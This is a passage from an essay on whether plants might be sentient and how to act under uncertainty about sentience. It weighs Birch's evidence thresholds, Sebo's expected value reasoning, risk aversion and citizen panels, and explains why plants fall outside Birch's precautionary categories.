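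Birch leaves plants out of his policy scheme. He compares plant sentience to an imagined second kind of sentience in animals, which needs no nervous system and guides the embryo before it has a brain. He thinks nobody could quite refute the existence of either, but that neither proposal gives us a reason to take precautions.

A defender of plant sentience could reply that this assumes an animal model. An animal grows first and then spends its life moving around, so if feelings are useful to it, they are useful for guiding movement. A plant grows all its life, and growth is most of its behaviour, so if sentience guides behaviour, in plants it would have to guide growth. Trewavas (2024) similarly complains in *Plant intelligence dux* that people see nature through "animal-tinted glasses", though he was defending plant intelligence, not answering Birch.

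The reply shows that the animal comparison can't prove that plants lack feelings. Birch doesn't need that proof, because he is asking whether plasticity is evidence that plants have feelings. It is evidence only if flexible growth is more likely in a plant with feelings than in one without. Embryos show that cells can produce very flexible growth through chemical and electrical signals alone. Unless someone finds plant growth that such signals can't explain, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1, and a different model of sentience doesn't raise it.

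The calcium waves, the clicks, the ether and the habituated *Mimosa* also have likelihood ratios of about 1. Combining them adds little, since several ratios of about 1 multiply to about 1. The lettuce-eater has learned a good deal about plants, but she has little reason to move far from her estimate of 0.02.

### What results would change people's minds

In the editorial *Intelligence without neurons*, Nick (2021) observes that the dispute has produced far more review articles than experiments. He asks for experiments designed to test whether plants do more than respond mechanically to stimuli, because results collected for other purposes won't settle the question.

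Birch thinks two findings would have to be taken seriously and would shake his confidence about plants. The first is behaviour comparable to that of an injured octopus, which scrapes at the wound with its beak. The octopus also comes to avoid the chamber where it felt the injury's effects, and to prefer one where it felt the effects of a local anaesthetic. The second is a structure in plants that could do what the relevant parts of an insect's or octopus's brain do.

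A plant version of the octopus experiment might divide one plant's roots between two pots. Researchers could injure the roots in both pots, then treat only one pot with a drug that blocks the wound signal. After the drug had worn off, they would see whether the plant put more new roots into the treated pot. Uninjured plants given the same drug should show no such preference. If they did, the drug might simply be acting as a fertiliser. Even if only injured plants favoured the treated pot, the reason might simply be that untreated wounds release something that slows nearby growth, so researchers would have to trace the mechanism. If the mechanism involved stored information about both pots, along with the feedback that Mallatt and colleagues say is missing, sceptics would find the result hard to dismiss. By contrast, a finding that peas can learn by association should change sceptics' views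 about learning but have very little effect on their views about pain.

Proponents should be ready to change their minds too. If several large, blind studies found that peas reliably grew toward where the light had last been but did not respond to the fan, proponents should stop claiming that Gagliano's peas learned. If someone traced *Mimosa*'s habituation to a simple change in the cells that fold the leaf, proponents should stop citing it as a sign of anything more, just as tracing the nematode's circuit weakened the argument based on its trade-offs.

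It is harder to say what evidence should change the views of someone who thinks plant sentience may be unlike anything in animals. They need to say in advance how a plant with this kind of sentience would behave differently from one without it.

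## Weighing possible suffering by its probability

With a credence of 0.02, the lettuce-eater thinks that plants almost certainly feel nothing. She still has to decide what to do about the other 2%. Sebo (2018), in *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, compares three principles for treating a being that may or may not be sentient:

- The incautionary principle permits people to treat it as non-sentient.
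- The precautionary principle requires them to treat it as sentient.
- The expected value principle requires them to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were.

Sebo finds the precautionary and expected value principles more plausible than the incautionary one, and concludes that people should treat many beings as having at least partial moral status. "Partial" here describes how much a being should count in a decision. A hedge either feels something or doesn't, so a 0.02 probability of sentience doesn't mean that it is 2% sentient.

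The incautionary principle has the advantage that nobody who follows it will ever give something up for the sake of an object that can't benefit. There is also an argument from liberty. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that John Stuart Mill would let society restrict people's freedom only when there is enough reason to believe that their actions harm others. Otherwise anyone could get a practice banned by alleging a speculative harm. But this argument is mainly about what the law may forbid, and it leaves open what a person should do in her own garden.

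Hardly anyone accepts the incautionary principle for other risks. Suppose a farmer about to burn a pile of brushwood thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that a child is hiding in it. He has to look first, even though the pile is probably empty. If a hedge has a one-in-fifty chance of being sentient, damaging it carries the same 2% chance of hurting somebody. The farmer doubts whether a child is there, while the doubt about the hedge is whether it can feel anything, but it is hard to see why that difference should matter.

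In *Plant Sentience and the Precautionary Principle*, Harnad advises going by "the preponderance of evidence", which is close to the incautionary principle. He calls the evidence that plants feel "next to zero", and if he is right, his conclusion about plants is reasonable. As a general rule, though, going by the preponderance of evidence would allow the farmer to light his fire.

The main argument for the precautionary principle is that the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Sebo thinks it is worse to treat a sentient being as an object than to treat an object as a sentient being.

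Treating insentient things as sentient can also be harmful, because it can lead people to put them ahead of beings that feel. If someone can carry either a dog or a potted fern out of a burning house, the precautionary principle requires her to treat both as sentient. She then can't justify saving the dog on the obvious grounds that it is far more likely to feel the flames.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, makes a more general objection to strong principles of precaution in law. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a principle that forbids creating risks "leads in no direction at all". A gardener who had to regard both a rose and the mildew on it as sentient would face this problem, because treating the rose might hurt the mildew and doing nothing might hurt the rose. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong add that "erring on the side of caution"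 doesn't specify which error to avoid. Someone most concerned about hurting fish will restrict fishing on weak evidence that fish are sentient, while someone most concerned about harming the people who fish will wait for strong evidence.

The expected value principle handles these cases better. The dog comes before the fern because the dog is more likely to be sentient, and the farmer checks the brushwood because looking is easy and burning a child is terrible. The principle is not only for utilitarians. In IEET's *Sebo on the Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2019), an interview with John Danaher, Sebo also discusses a Kantian version. *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* cites uses of expected value that predate Sebo's, including one by Oscar Horta in 2010, and counts this approach as precautionary reasoning in a broad sense. Sebo accepts that his conclusions make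 morality more demanding and more often leave people clueless about what they ought to do.

### A rule for taking precautions

The expected value principle can be put as a rule about precautions. Let *p* be the probability that a being is sentient, *h* the harm an act would do it if it were, and *c* the cost of a precaution that would prevent the harm, in the same units as *h*. The expected harm is *p* × *h*, and the precaution is worth taking when

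*p* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose a hypothetical spray could harmlessly numb a hedge before pruning. If the trouble of spraying is 1 unit (*c* = 1), and being pruned without it would be 100 times as bad for a hedge that could feel (*h* = 100), the break-even credence is 1/100, or 0.01. At *p* = 0.02, the expected harm is 2 units, so the gardener should spray. At *p* = 0.005, it is 0.5 units, so she doesn't need to.

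The other principles fit the same formula if she replaces her real credence with a fixed number. The incautionary principle allows her to treat *p* as 0, and the precautionary principle requires her to treat it as 1.

| Credence | Incautionary | Precautionary | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | No need to spray | Spray | Spray, since 2 > 1 |
| 0.005 | No need to spray | Spray | No need to spray, since 0.5 < 1 |

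If spraying imposed a burden of 50 units, the precautionary principle would still require it, because 50 is less than the possible harm of 100. At a credence of 0.02, the expected harm is 2 units, so she would bear a burden 25 times as large.

This is the same calculation as Birch's odds formula for scientific advisers. Spraying a hedge that feels nothing wastes 1 unit, while failing to spray one that feels results in a net loss of 99 units (the 100 units of harm minus the 1 unit she saved by not spraying). His formula therefore gives the same break-even credence of 0.01.

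New evidence often makes no difference to what she should do. She should spray the hedge if her credence rises from 0.02 to 0.10, but she should already have been spraying it at 0.02. The rise changes what she should do only for precautions whose burden is between 2 and 10 units.

She also has to consider what other good she could do in the same time. Suppose she could spend the minute getting a fishmonger to stun a crab before boiling it, and that for the crab *p* is 0.5 and *h* is 100. That would prevent an expected harm of 50, so she should help the crab, even though spraying the hedge would be better than doing nothing. Sebo similarly recommends giving priority to beings that are more likely to matter, other things being equal. This makes the principle less demanding about plants but not overall, because she still has to spend the minute helping some being.

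### What the rule implies for plants

Sebo thinks plants have a low but non-zero probability of being sentient. He accepts that they have no brains or neurons, but points out that they perceive, communicate and behave. He considers the stakes very high because plants make up about 80% of the world's biomass and people kill them in enormous quantities.

However, biomass is a poor guide to the stakes, because much of it is wood, and most of the cells in wood are dead. Applying the rule requires knowing how much an act would harm each subject and how many subjects it would affect. For plants, people know even less about these than about *p*.

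Nobody knows how intensely a plant would feel pleasure or pain if it were sentient. Sebo (2023) assumes in *The Rebugnant Conclusion* that animals with larger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for both. That assumption gives no clear answer for a bristlecone pine, which has no brain but can live for more than 4,000 years.

Suppose the lettuce-eater thinks that *if* a hedge is sentient, there is a 90% chance that pruning would hurt it by 1 unit and a 10% chance that it would hurt it by 1,000. Her average for *h* is then about 101, and at *p* = 0.02 she should spray. Nearly all of that average comes from the 10% chance of severe pain. If she lowers the severe figure from 1,000 to 100, the average falls to about 11, the expected harm falls to about 0.2, and she should not spray. No one has done an experiment that would show which figure is better.

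She also can't estimate *p* and *h* separately, because how much a plant could suffer depends on what makes it sentient. Every living cell might have some faint feeling, or a plant might have a unified point of view and something like an animal's pain. If the first possibility accounts for most of her 0.02, multiplying the whole 0.02 by the pain an animal would feel would overstate the expected harm. She should instead use the harm she'd expect under each theory that makes plants sentient, weighted by how likely that theory is.

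Then there is the question of what would be bad for a plant. Pruning might be a relief, in which case numbing the hedge would deprive it of something pleasant. If the possible pain and the possible relief are both 100 units, and *q* is the probability that pruning would hurt a sentient hedge, the expected benefit of spraying is

*p* × (2*q* − 1) × 100.

At *q* = 0.5 this is zero, whatever *p* is. At *p* = 0.02, *q* has to be above 0.75 before spraying is worth a cost of 1. Evolution gives some reason to put *q* above 0.5, since a plant that enjoyed damage would be unlikely to do well. But plants lose leaves to grazing animals all the time, and some grasses grow back vigorously, so it is not obvious that evolution justifies putting *q* above 0.75.

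Even counting the possible subjects is difficult. A lawn could be one subject, one for each shoot, or something in between. Trewavas locates consciousness in the growing tips, and an oak has thousands of them.

So Sebo's conclusion that plants deserve some consideration is easier to accept than any particular figure for how much they deserve. It gives the lettuce-eater a reason not to destroy plants needlessly, provided that destroying them is more likely to be bad for them than good, but it doesn't settle how much inconvenience she should accept to spare a hedge.

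### Very large numbers and very small probabilities

When an act affects *n* beings of the same kind, the expected harm is *n* × *p* × *h*, where *p* is the probability that each being can suffer and *h* is the harm to each if it can. A lawn can easily have a million shoots of grass. If each shoot has a one-in-a-million chance of being a separate subject that mowing would hurt by 100 units, the expected harm is 100 units, the same as if mowing were certain to hurt one being by 100 units. By this calculation, even someone who is almost sure that grass feels nothing would have to treat mowing as serious.

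Sebo discusses two problems of this kind and gives both joke names. The "rebugnant conclusion" is a pun on Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". Sebo illustrates Parfit's argument with a million people who each have a million units of pleasure. A world with twice as many people, each with one unit less, seems better. Doubling the population again and taking another unit from each person seems better still. After enough steps, everyone has only one unit of pleasure, but so many people exist that the total is far greater. Anyone who thinks the best world is the one with the most pleasure has to prefer this crowded world, which Parfit found repugnant.

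Sebo substitutes bugs for the people with barely happy lives. If a large population of ants would have more total pleasure than a small population of humans, utilitarianism implies that people should bring about the ants, other things being equal. This would follow even if there were no doubt that ants feel. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that an average insect has only a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. The roughly 10¹⁹ insects would then together have as much capacity as 10 trillion people, over a thousand times the human population.

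"Pascal's bugging" adds uncertainty about sentience. The name goes back to Pascal's Wager, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes as an argument for taking steps to believe in God. The usual version holds that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth more than any finite sacrifice. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky turned this into "Pascal's mugging", which needs only very large finite rewards. In Sebo's telling, a mugger asks for $10 and promises to bring back $20 tomorrow. The victim should refuse if she thinks he'll probably break his promise. But he keeps raising the offer, and if she thinks there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that he'll return with $100 billion, the expected return on her $10 is $100.

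In Pascal's bugging, the huge reward is the welfare of bugs, or of something smaller. Microbes certainly exist in huge numbers, but the chance that they are sentient is tiny, and they would feel very little if they were. With enough of them, their total expected welfare could still exceed that of all humans and other large animals. Sebo thinks nematodes are good candidates for such a case, since each would feel very little, if anything, but by one estimate they may together have most of the world's neurons.

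Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* gives an example involving marine arthropods such as krill, of which there are about 10²⁰. Suppose a project would reach one in 10,000 of them and has a one-in-10,000 chance of succeeding, in which case it would improve each of their lives by 1 unit. Its expected value is 10¹² units. That is about four times the value of a project certain to improve the life of every farmed shrimp by the same amount, which would be worth 2.3 × 10¹¹ units because there are 230 billion farmed shrimps at a time.

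Large numbers also make ordinary decisions hard to assess. Rethink Priorities gives the example of bird-safe glass, which could save over a billion birds a year. Many of those birds would eat insects. If insects might be sentient, the effect on them could outweigh the effect on the birds, and nobody can say with much confidence whether that effect would be good or bad. Sebo considers whether climate change could increase total pleasure in the world for a while by favouring smaller animals.

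Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory. People are biased towards beings like themselves and bad at grasping large numbers, so the conclusions would seem absurd even if true. These biases are a fair reason to trust the feeling of absurdity less, but they aren't evidence that the conclusions are true, or that anyone should act on a number produced by multiplying a guess of one in a billion by 10²⁰.

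People who reject the conclusions can give up part of utilitarianism, such as the claim that pleasures add up across beings or that people must always bring about the best outcome. This only partly solves the problem, because any theory with a duty not to harm others still needs a view about risking harm to a great many beings that probably can't be harmed.

Sebo also thinks people may be able to avoid the conclusions in practice, because they have little idea how to help a microbe. He admits that this depends on how little they know. If they know nothing, they can leave microbes out of the calculation, but knowing even very little only adds another small number to multiply by, which a large enough population can also offset.

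### Ignoring very small probabilities

A more direct remedy is to treat any probability below some cutoff as zero. This would block the mugger's argument, and it fits how people live, since they ignore the risk of meteorites when they go out. But it doesn't let the lettuce-eater ignore plants, because her credence of 0.02 is 200 times the highest of the usual cutoffs, 1 in 10,000. To use such a cutoff, she would first have to argue that her credence should be much lower, as Harnad would.

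A cutoff also produces odd jumps. If the cutoff is a 1 in 10,000 probability of sentience, a being with a probability of 1 in 10,001 counts for nothing. If a slightly better experiment raises the estimate to 1 in 9,999, and there are 10²⁰ such beings, they suddenly matter more than nearly everything else. The cutoff makes the calculation less sensible near the line, and very large numbers can still dominate it above the line.

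It is also unclear what the cutoff should apply to. If 1,000 species each have an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of being sentient, each species falls below the cutoff when considered alone, so a company could destroy all of them without considering their possible suffering. But the chance that at least one is sentient is about 5%, and few people would consider a 5% chance of causing mass suffering negligible. A defender of cutoffs can reply that people should apply them to whole plans instead of single species. That is better, but it requires a way to decide which acts belong to the same plan, for example when someone destroys one species a year.

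In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2025) avoids such calculations by asking whether a being's sentience is a realistic possibility and then testing whether each precaution is proportionate. People who want to keep using numbers can instead change how they weigh a gamble.

### Three kinds of risk aversion

Multiplying *p* by *h* is risk-neutral, so a certain loss of 1 unit counts as just as bad as a 1% chance of losing 100. Many people don't choose this way, and they aren't obviously irrational. For example, they pay more for insurance than they can expect to get back.

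*Navigating Uncertainty about Sentience* (Clatterbuck and Fischer, 2024) applies this idea to animals. Maximising expected value tends to favour huge populations that are probably not sentient over smaller populations that almost certainly are. Clatterbuck and Fischer argue that people can reject this result without making the common claim that a given amount of pain matters more in a human than in a shrimp, which looks like favouritism. Someone can hold that equal suffering matters equally, whoever feels it, and still reach a different verdict because of her attitude to risk. But there is more than one such attitude, and they support different verdicts.

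Someone who is averse to bad outcomes gives extra weight to the worst possibility, which here is that plants feel and people are hurting them in vast numbers. A person may instead be averse to making no difference, and so give extra weight to the chance that plants feel nothing and the time and money she spends protecting them are wasted.

In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, a person shrinks the probabilities of the better outcomes. A simple way to do this is to square them.

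1. If the lettuce-eater is averse to bad outcomes, the better outcome of *not* spraying is that the hedge feels nothing. At *p* = 0.02 its probability is 0.98, which she squares to get 0.96. That leaves about 0.04 for the bad outcome, so she treats the expected harm as about 4 instead of 2.
2. If she is averse to making no difference, the better outcome of spraying is that it spares the hedge some pain. Its probability is 0.02, which she squares to get 0.0004. She treats the expected benefit as 0.04, far below the cost of 1.

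| Attitude | Break-even credence | At *p* = 0.02 | At *p* = 0.007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral about risk | 0.01 | Spray | Don't spray |
| Averse to bad outcomes | 0.005 | Spray | Spray |
| Averse to making no difference | 0.10 | Don't spray | Don't spray |

At a probability of 0.02, someone averse to making no difference would reach the opposite conclusion from someone neutral about risk, and at 0.007 someone averse to bad outcomes would. Three people with these attitudes could therefore agree about every experiment on plants, and about how much a plant would suffer, and still disagree about the spray. Squaring is only an illustration, and a milder aversion would move the break-even points less. With the crab from the fishmonger's, at *p* = 0.5, all three would give up the 1 unit. Rethink Priorities recommends looking for options like this, which do well under different attitudes to risk.

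Aversion to bad outcomes doesn't help against Pascal's bugging, because it roughly doubles the weight of the microbes when probabilities are very small. Aversion to making no difference helps somewhat. In the example of the marine arthropods, squaring the one-in-10,000 chance of success cuts the value of the long shot from 10¹² to 10⁸, far below the value of helping the farmed shrimps. But a large enough population can still outweigh the squared probability. If there were 10,000 times as many arthropods, the long shot would again have the higher value.

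Hilary Greaves and colleagues objected in 2022 that someone who minds very much about making no difference seems to care about being the cause of something good, when she ought to care about how much good there is. This is a strong objection to extreme versions of the attitude. If a thousand people each turn down an independent 2% chance of doing enormous good because they would probably make no difference, each will probably be right, but about 20 enormous goods will fail to happen.

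With plants, though, the chances aren't independent, because they all depend on the single fact of whether hedges feel. If hedges feel nothing, nobody who sprays one does any good, however many people spray and for however many years. The usual reassurance about expected value, that the wins will make up for the losses in the long run, therefore doesn't apply. That doesn't prove that neutrality is wrong, but it makes reluctance to bet heavily on plants easier to understand.

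Someone who worries that her efforts will make no difference can also spread them. If she helps five kinds of animal, each with an independent 10% chance of being sentient, there is about a 41% chance that she helps at least one that is sentient. If either all five are sentient or none are, the chance stays at 10%. Adding several species of grass would probably raise the chance very little, since it's hard to imagine that ryegrass is sentient and fescue isn't.

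The remaining attitude is aversion to ill-founded probabilities. A credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads can come from watching a thousand tosses or from knowing nothing about the coin, and some people are less willing to bet in the second case. Rethink Priorities imagines a project that will either raise or lower the total welfare of wild animals by 100 units. The probability of raising it could be anything from 0.35 to 0.67. The average is 0.51, so the expected gain is 2 units, and someone neutral about risk would go ahead. Going ahead seems reckless, though, when the 0.51 is little more than the middle of a wide range of guesses.

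The lettuce-eater's 0.02 is at least as shaky. Suppose she decides that any credence between 0.005 and 0.02 would be reasonable. Spraying is worthwhile at the top of that range but not at the bottom, and on one view of such cases, she may do either. Playing safe could also lead her to either choice. Spraying costs exactly 1, and its expected benefit might be only 0.5, so she won't spray if she wants to avoid doubtful benefits. But if she is more concerned to avoid doubtful harms, she will spray, because not spraying might mean an expected harm of 2. She could also put the money into research that might narrow the range.

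With this many attitudes available, she could easily pick whichever one lets her leave the hedge alone. One check is whether she has the same attitude when plants aren't involved. Most smoke alarms never make any difference to anyone. If she has one in her hall and thinks it was money well spent, she needs a better reason for refusing to spray the hedge than that it would probably be a waste of time.

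## Setting a threshold of evidence for precaution

The lettuce-eater can settle on her own credence and attitude to risk, but a government writing an animal welfare law needs one rule for people who disagree about both. If the rule depended on a probability, each side would argue for the probability that suited it. The government could instead set a threshold of evidence. Once the evidence that some kind of being is sentient meets that threshold, the government has to consider precautions, even if nobody agrees on a probability. Fischer and colleagues describe such frameworks as ways of deciding when a risk is high enough to act on.

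### Birch's 2017 bar

Birch (2017), in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, proposed an evidence threshold for animal welfare law, called BAR. It applies to whole orders, which are large groups of related species. An order meets the threshold if at least one experiment has found statistically significant evidence of at least one "credible indicator" of sentience in one of its species. Under a companion rule, ACT, lawmakers should then include cost-effective protections for the animals in that order.

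Three commentators thought that one indicator was too few to justify protection. In *Refining the precautionary framework*, Birch (2017) replied that the list of credible indicators should be short and demanding. Nociceptors alone wouldn't count, but a hermit crab's trade-off between avoiding a shock and keeping a good shell would, because the crab has to combine information about the shock with information about something it values. He conceded that a single indicator may sometimes call for urgent research instead of immediate protection. He also agreed that lawmakers could extend protection from an animal order that meets the threshold to its close relatives.

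Simon Leadbeater wanted to reverse the burden of proof by presuming that every animal is sentient until strong evidence shows otherwise. Birch answered that nobody has a clear standard for evidence of non-sentience, and that without one, the presumption has little effect. The European Union's Lisbon Treaty says that animals are sentient beings, but European laws protect only some animals, which legislators choose case by case.

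Rachael Brown objected that BAR would exclude some animals despite good evidence that they are sentient. For a rarely studied species, scientists may have several weak but consistent signs of sentience and no statistically significant result. Suppose four independent observations each have a likelihood ratio of 1.8. Together they multiply the odds of sentience by about 10, and would raise a credence of 0.10 to about 0.54. One significant experiment with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the same credence only to 0.25, yet only the animal in that experiment would satisfy BAR.

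Brown's point about evidence is right, but Birch resists it because of what happens when people with opposed interests argue over a law. In 2005 a European scientific panel overstated the case that decapods feel pain. The UK's bioscience sector replied in 2009 that "extensive studies" had found no evidence of it, although there had been no extensive studies and some recent experiments had found such evidence. Each side had grounds to distrust the other's judgement. Birch wanted a standard that both could accept beforehand, and "several weak signs" doesn't provide one. There is some very poor evidence of sentience even in single-celled organisms, and Brown doesn't specify how much better the evidence would have to be.

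The cut-off for statistical significance can change. Some psychologists want to lower it from the usual 5% to 0.5%, and Birch says that BAR should follow if scientists adopt the change. Elwood's results on crustaceans would then fall short until somebody repeated the experiments with more animals, even though nobody had learned anything new about crabs.

### Five views of what sentience requires

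In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch no longer requires one significant experiment. The book also covers unresponsive patients, fetuses and lab-grown brain tissue, and no single test would suit them all. He starts from the theories that scientists hold about which brain mechanisms a being needs in order to feel, and picks out five positions that policymakers should take seriously:

| Position | What sentience requires | Which beings could be sentient |
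|---|---|---|
| R1 | Brain mechanisms that only primates have | Humans and other primates |
| R2 | Mechanisms that only the mammalian neocortex has | Mammals |
| R3 | The neocortex, or another brain structure that does a similar job | Mammals, birds and possibly some invertebrates |
| R4 | The midbrain and connected regions beneath the cortex | Vertebrates |
| R5 | The midbrain, or another brain structure that does a similar job | Vertebrates and some invertebrates, such as insects |

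Scientists disagree about which of the five positions is correct, but Birch thinks they could all agree that each has enough evidence behind it to matter in practice. He proposes this as a "meta-consensus", though Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that he also discusses reputable theorists who reject it.

The range excludes the view that only beings with language can feel, because people who temporarily lose their language after a brain injury can often describe afterwards what they experienced. It also excludes the view that feeling depends on the cerebellum, the part of the brain with the most neurons. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, has about 69 billion neurons to the cortex's 16 billion, yet people born without one have trouble controlling their movements and can otherwise develop normally. Views on which a spinal cord or any living tissue is enough for feeling also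 fall outside the range. Birch thinks these views have too little evidence in their favour to guide decisions that change people's lives, though he doesn't claim to have refuted them.

Doctors already apply a threshold of evidence for precaution. When a patient's brain has died but the heart is still beating, surgeons may remove organs for transplant, and no court would stop them on the grounds that every living cell might have feelings.

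### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

Birch uses the five positions to sort beings into categories. A being is a *sentience candidate* if the evidence meets two conditions:

1. It implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore.
2. It is rich enough for people to identify risks to the being's welfare and to design and assess precautions.

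Birch does not assign a number to "realistic possibility". One UK government scale uses the phrase only for probabilities of 40% or more, which he considers too strict, so a being can be a candidate even if it is probably not sentient. Calling something "irresponsible" is also a value judgement, and he accepts that experts are partly making one when they classify an animal.

Because of the condition about precautions, two animals that are equally likely to be sentient can end up in different categories. The condition is defensible, even though it looks unfair to the less studied animal, because a law has to specify what farmers must do, and a rule based on a guess about what hurts a snail could make things worse for the snail. But the condition also creates a bad incentive, since a company that never studies its animals might avoid regulation. To address this, Birch adds a second category,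 the *investigation priority*. A being belongs in it if it falls short of candidacy, further research could plausibly make it a candidate, and people affect it in ways that would then call for precautions. He wants to require companies that farm unregulated animals in either category to get a licence and, where necessary, to pay for research into the animals' welfare.

This partly avoids the sudden jumps that numerical cutoffs produce. When a being moves from priority to candidate, people discuss precautions for it and may decide to take none. Birch says that even if dust mites became candidates, people might find nothing proportionate to do for them.

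### Four tests for a precaution

Once a being is a sentience candidate, Birch thinks it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that might cause it suffering without considering what precautions would be proportionate. A precaution is proportionate if it adequately addresses the risk without being more burdensome than the risk warrants. The duty to consider precautions applies even to a cook who is convinced that crabs feel nothing.

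The underlying principle is that people should not cause gratuitous suffering, which is suffering that comes from an indefensible activity, or from a defensible one without proportionate precautions. Birch chose it because utilitarians, Kantians and followers of the major religions can all accept it for their own reasons. Adenitire (2026), in *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator*, worries that seeking such wide agreement will leave animals with only minimal protection. This is a real drawback, but Birch presents the principle as a minimum, and anyone can argue for more.

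Birch wants experts to decide which beings are candidates for sentience, and ordinary citizens to judge which precautions are proportionate. A panel of at least 150 people, selected at random to represent the population, would divide into groups of 10 to 25 to discuss a list of options. They would apply four tests in order. If a farm kills adult crickets by a slow method, for example, the panel might consider an advice leaflet, a rule requiring a faster method, and a ban on cricket farming.

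1. **Permissibility in principle.** Could the option ever be acceptable, given human rights law and the public's shared values? All three options probably pass.
2. **Adequacy.** Does it reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if that is impossible, by as much as any permissible option could? The leaflet fails if most farmers would ignore it.
3. **Reasonable necessity.** Does it avoid costs beyond those needed for adequacy? If the faster method is adequate, the ban fails.
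4. **Consistency.** Does it fit with how people treat similar risks, including any that the precaution itself creates? If the law lets shrimp farmers use the slow method, the panel would need a reason for the difference or would have to recommend changing the shrimp rule too.

Experts would estimate how much each option reduces the risk, and the citizens would decide how much reduction is enough. The probability and severity of suffering therefore still matter, as they do in a calculation of expected harm, but nobody has to multiply them. The panel would never consider microbes, however many there are, because the evidence that they are sentient doesn't meet the threshold.

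Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that such panels would work well. Whoever writes the list of options has a lot of power, the science is hard to learn in a few days, and a new panel would have to meet for every policy and again whenever important evidence appeared. Birch would publish the list in advance and let outside groups force additions. This helps with the first problem but not much with the others.

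They also expect panels to favour humans. They calculate that if seats were allocated by each species' population, probability of sentience and capacity for feeling, insects could have about a hundred representatives for every human one, even with only a 10% chance that an insect has a millionth of a person's sentience. Such a panel is unlikely, but the calculation shows that what counts as proportionate depends heavily on who deliberates.

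The division between experts and citizens is also not entirely clean. *Sentience and society*, a commentary on the book, argues that Birch takes too little account of the values that enter the science itself. Experts decide what the panel will never discuss, which is the most important decision for plants.

### Insects and spiders

Birch classifies all adult insects as sentience candidates based on several kinds of evidence, including evidence that bumblebees trade off heat against sugar. Honeybees searching a maze with many arms avoid the arms they have already visited, which suggests that they keep track of where they have been. Fruit flies can learn to connect a visual cue with an event that follows it after a delay, but a distraction during the delay disrupts this learning, as if it needed attention. Insects also have a brain structure called the central complex, which Andrew Barron and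 Colin Klein compare to the vertebrate midbrain because it combines information about the insect's body and surroundings to guide its behaviour.

Birch considers none of this evidence conclusive, but he thinks that together it establishes a realistic possibility of sentience. This resembles the reasoning from converging evidence that Rachael Brown had asked him to allow, although many of the insect experiments produced statistically significant results.

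Most of the behavioural evidence comes from bees and fruit flies, out of about a million known insect species. Birch counts the other insects as sentience candidates too, because the central complex varies little from one insect to another. He accepts the same kind of inference for sharks and lampreys, whose midbrains resemble those of better-studied fish, and he thinks it would be a double standard to refuse it for beetles. This multiplies the number of candidate species by at least twenty. He calls it a delicate judgement, and says that another panel of experts might reasonably count only bees and flies as candidates and treat other insects as investigation priorities.

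Being a sentience candidate doesn't give an insect anything like human rights. In *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World*, Birch (2026) argues that granting robust rights to individual insects is untenable.

Insect larvae are investigation priorities because their central complex hasn't fully developed. This classification matters because insect farms often kill their animals as larvae, but it is also one of the weaker points in the scheme. According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, the more popular theories link consciousness to connections among neural elements, not to one particular region. On those theories, the maturity of the central complex may not be the right test.

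Spiders are priorities too. In one experiment that Birch describes, researchers let a hunting spider of the genus *Portia* get into position to attack its prey, hid the prey behind a shutter for 90 seconds, and then revealed either the same kind of prey or a different one. The spiders were much less likely to attack if the prey had changed. They may have remembered what they had seen, or their posture may have suited only the first kind of prey. A professor of zoological medicine also reports that tarantulas rub a limb where a needle has gone in, and react less after a dose of opioids. Birch counts this as a reason to run controlled experiments, whose results could easily move spiders into the higher category.

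### Why plants fall into neither category

Plants aren't sentience candidates, because a plant would not be sentient on any of the five positions. Nobody has found anything in a plant that performs the function of a neocortex or a midbrain. Birch rejects the argument from flexible growth, and the other well-known experiments give little reason to think that plants feel. Plants also fail the condition about precautions, because nobody knows whether pruning would be good or bad for a sentient hedge.

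It is less obvious why plants aren't investigation priorities. People affect plants enormously, so the exclusion depends on whether further research could plausibly make them sentience candidates. Birch thinks it couldn't, although he has said which discoveries would make him less confident. He does list the nematode as a priority, despite his doubts about its trade-offs. A ring of about 185 neurons in the nematode's head combines information from several senses. Researchers can therefore investigate whether this tiny brain functions at all like a midbrain, whereas in plants they would first have to find a structure to investigate.

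This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it could keep evidence scarce. Plant scientists have run few experiments designed to look for feeling, and plants won't become a priority until somebody finds evidence of it. Under this classification, anyone can still injure the divided roots of a plant and test which pot it prefers, but governments have no urgent duty to pay for the experiment, and lettuce growers don't need a licence.

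The classification also doesn't settle what the lettuce-eater should do at home, since Birch is writing mainly about the policies of governments and organisations such as farms and hospitals. The lettuce-eater could agree that lawmakers should ignore plants and still numb her own hedge because of her credence of 0.02.

### Lakhany's dilemma

Birch wants people with very different theories of consciousness to be able to accept his framework. He even treats biopsychism, the view that all living things feel, as a reasonable hypothesis. Lakhany (2026) argues in *Walking the Tightrope* that Birch's framework can't be neutral in this way and also guide action. If any reasonable theory can make a being a sentience candidate, then biopsychism makes all living things candidates, and the category no longer helps anyone decide what to protect. If only theories with scientific support can do so, the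 framework gives guidance but is no longer neutral, because it excludes plants for lacking evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant to whether plants feel.

Birch's book contains an answer to this in its distinction between a view that people may reasonably hold and one with enough evidence to base policy on. A biopsychist can keep believing that plants feel, and hope for evidence, while admitting that her view is speculative and that the law shouldn't yet depend on it. She might accept this for the same reason a religious person accepts laws that don't assume her religion is true.

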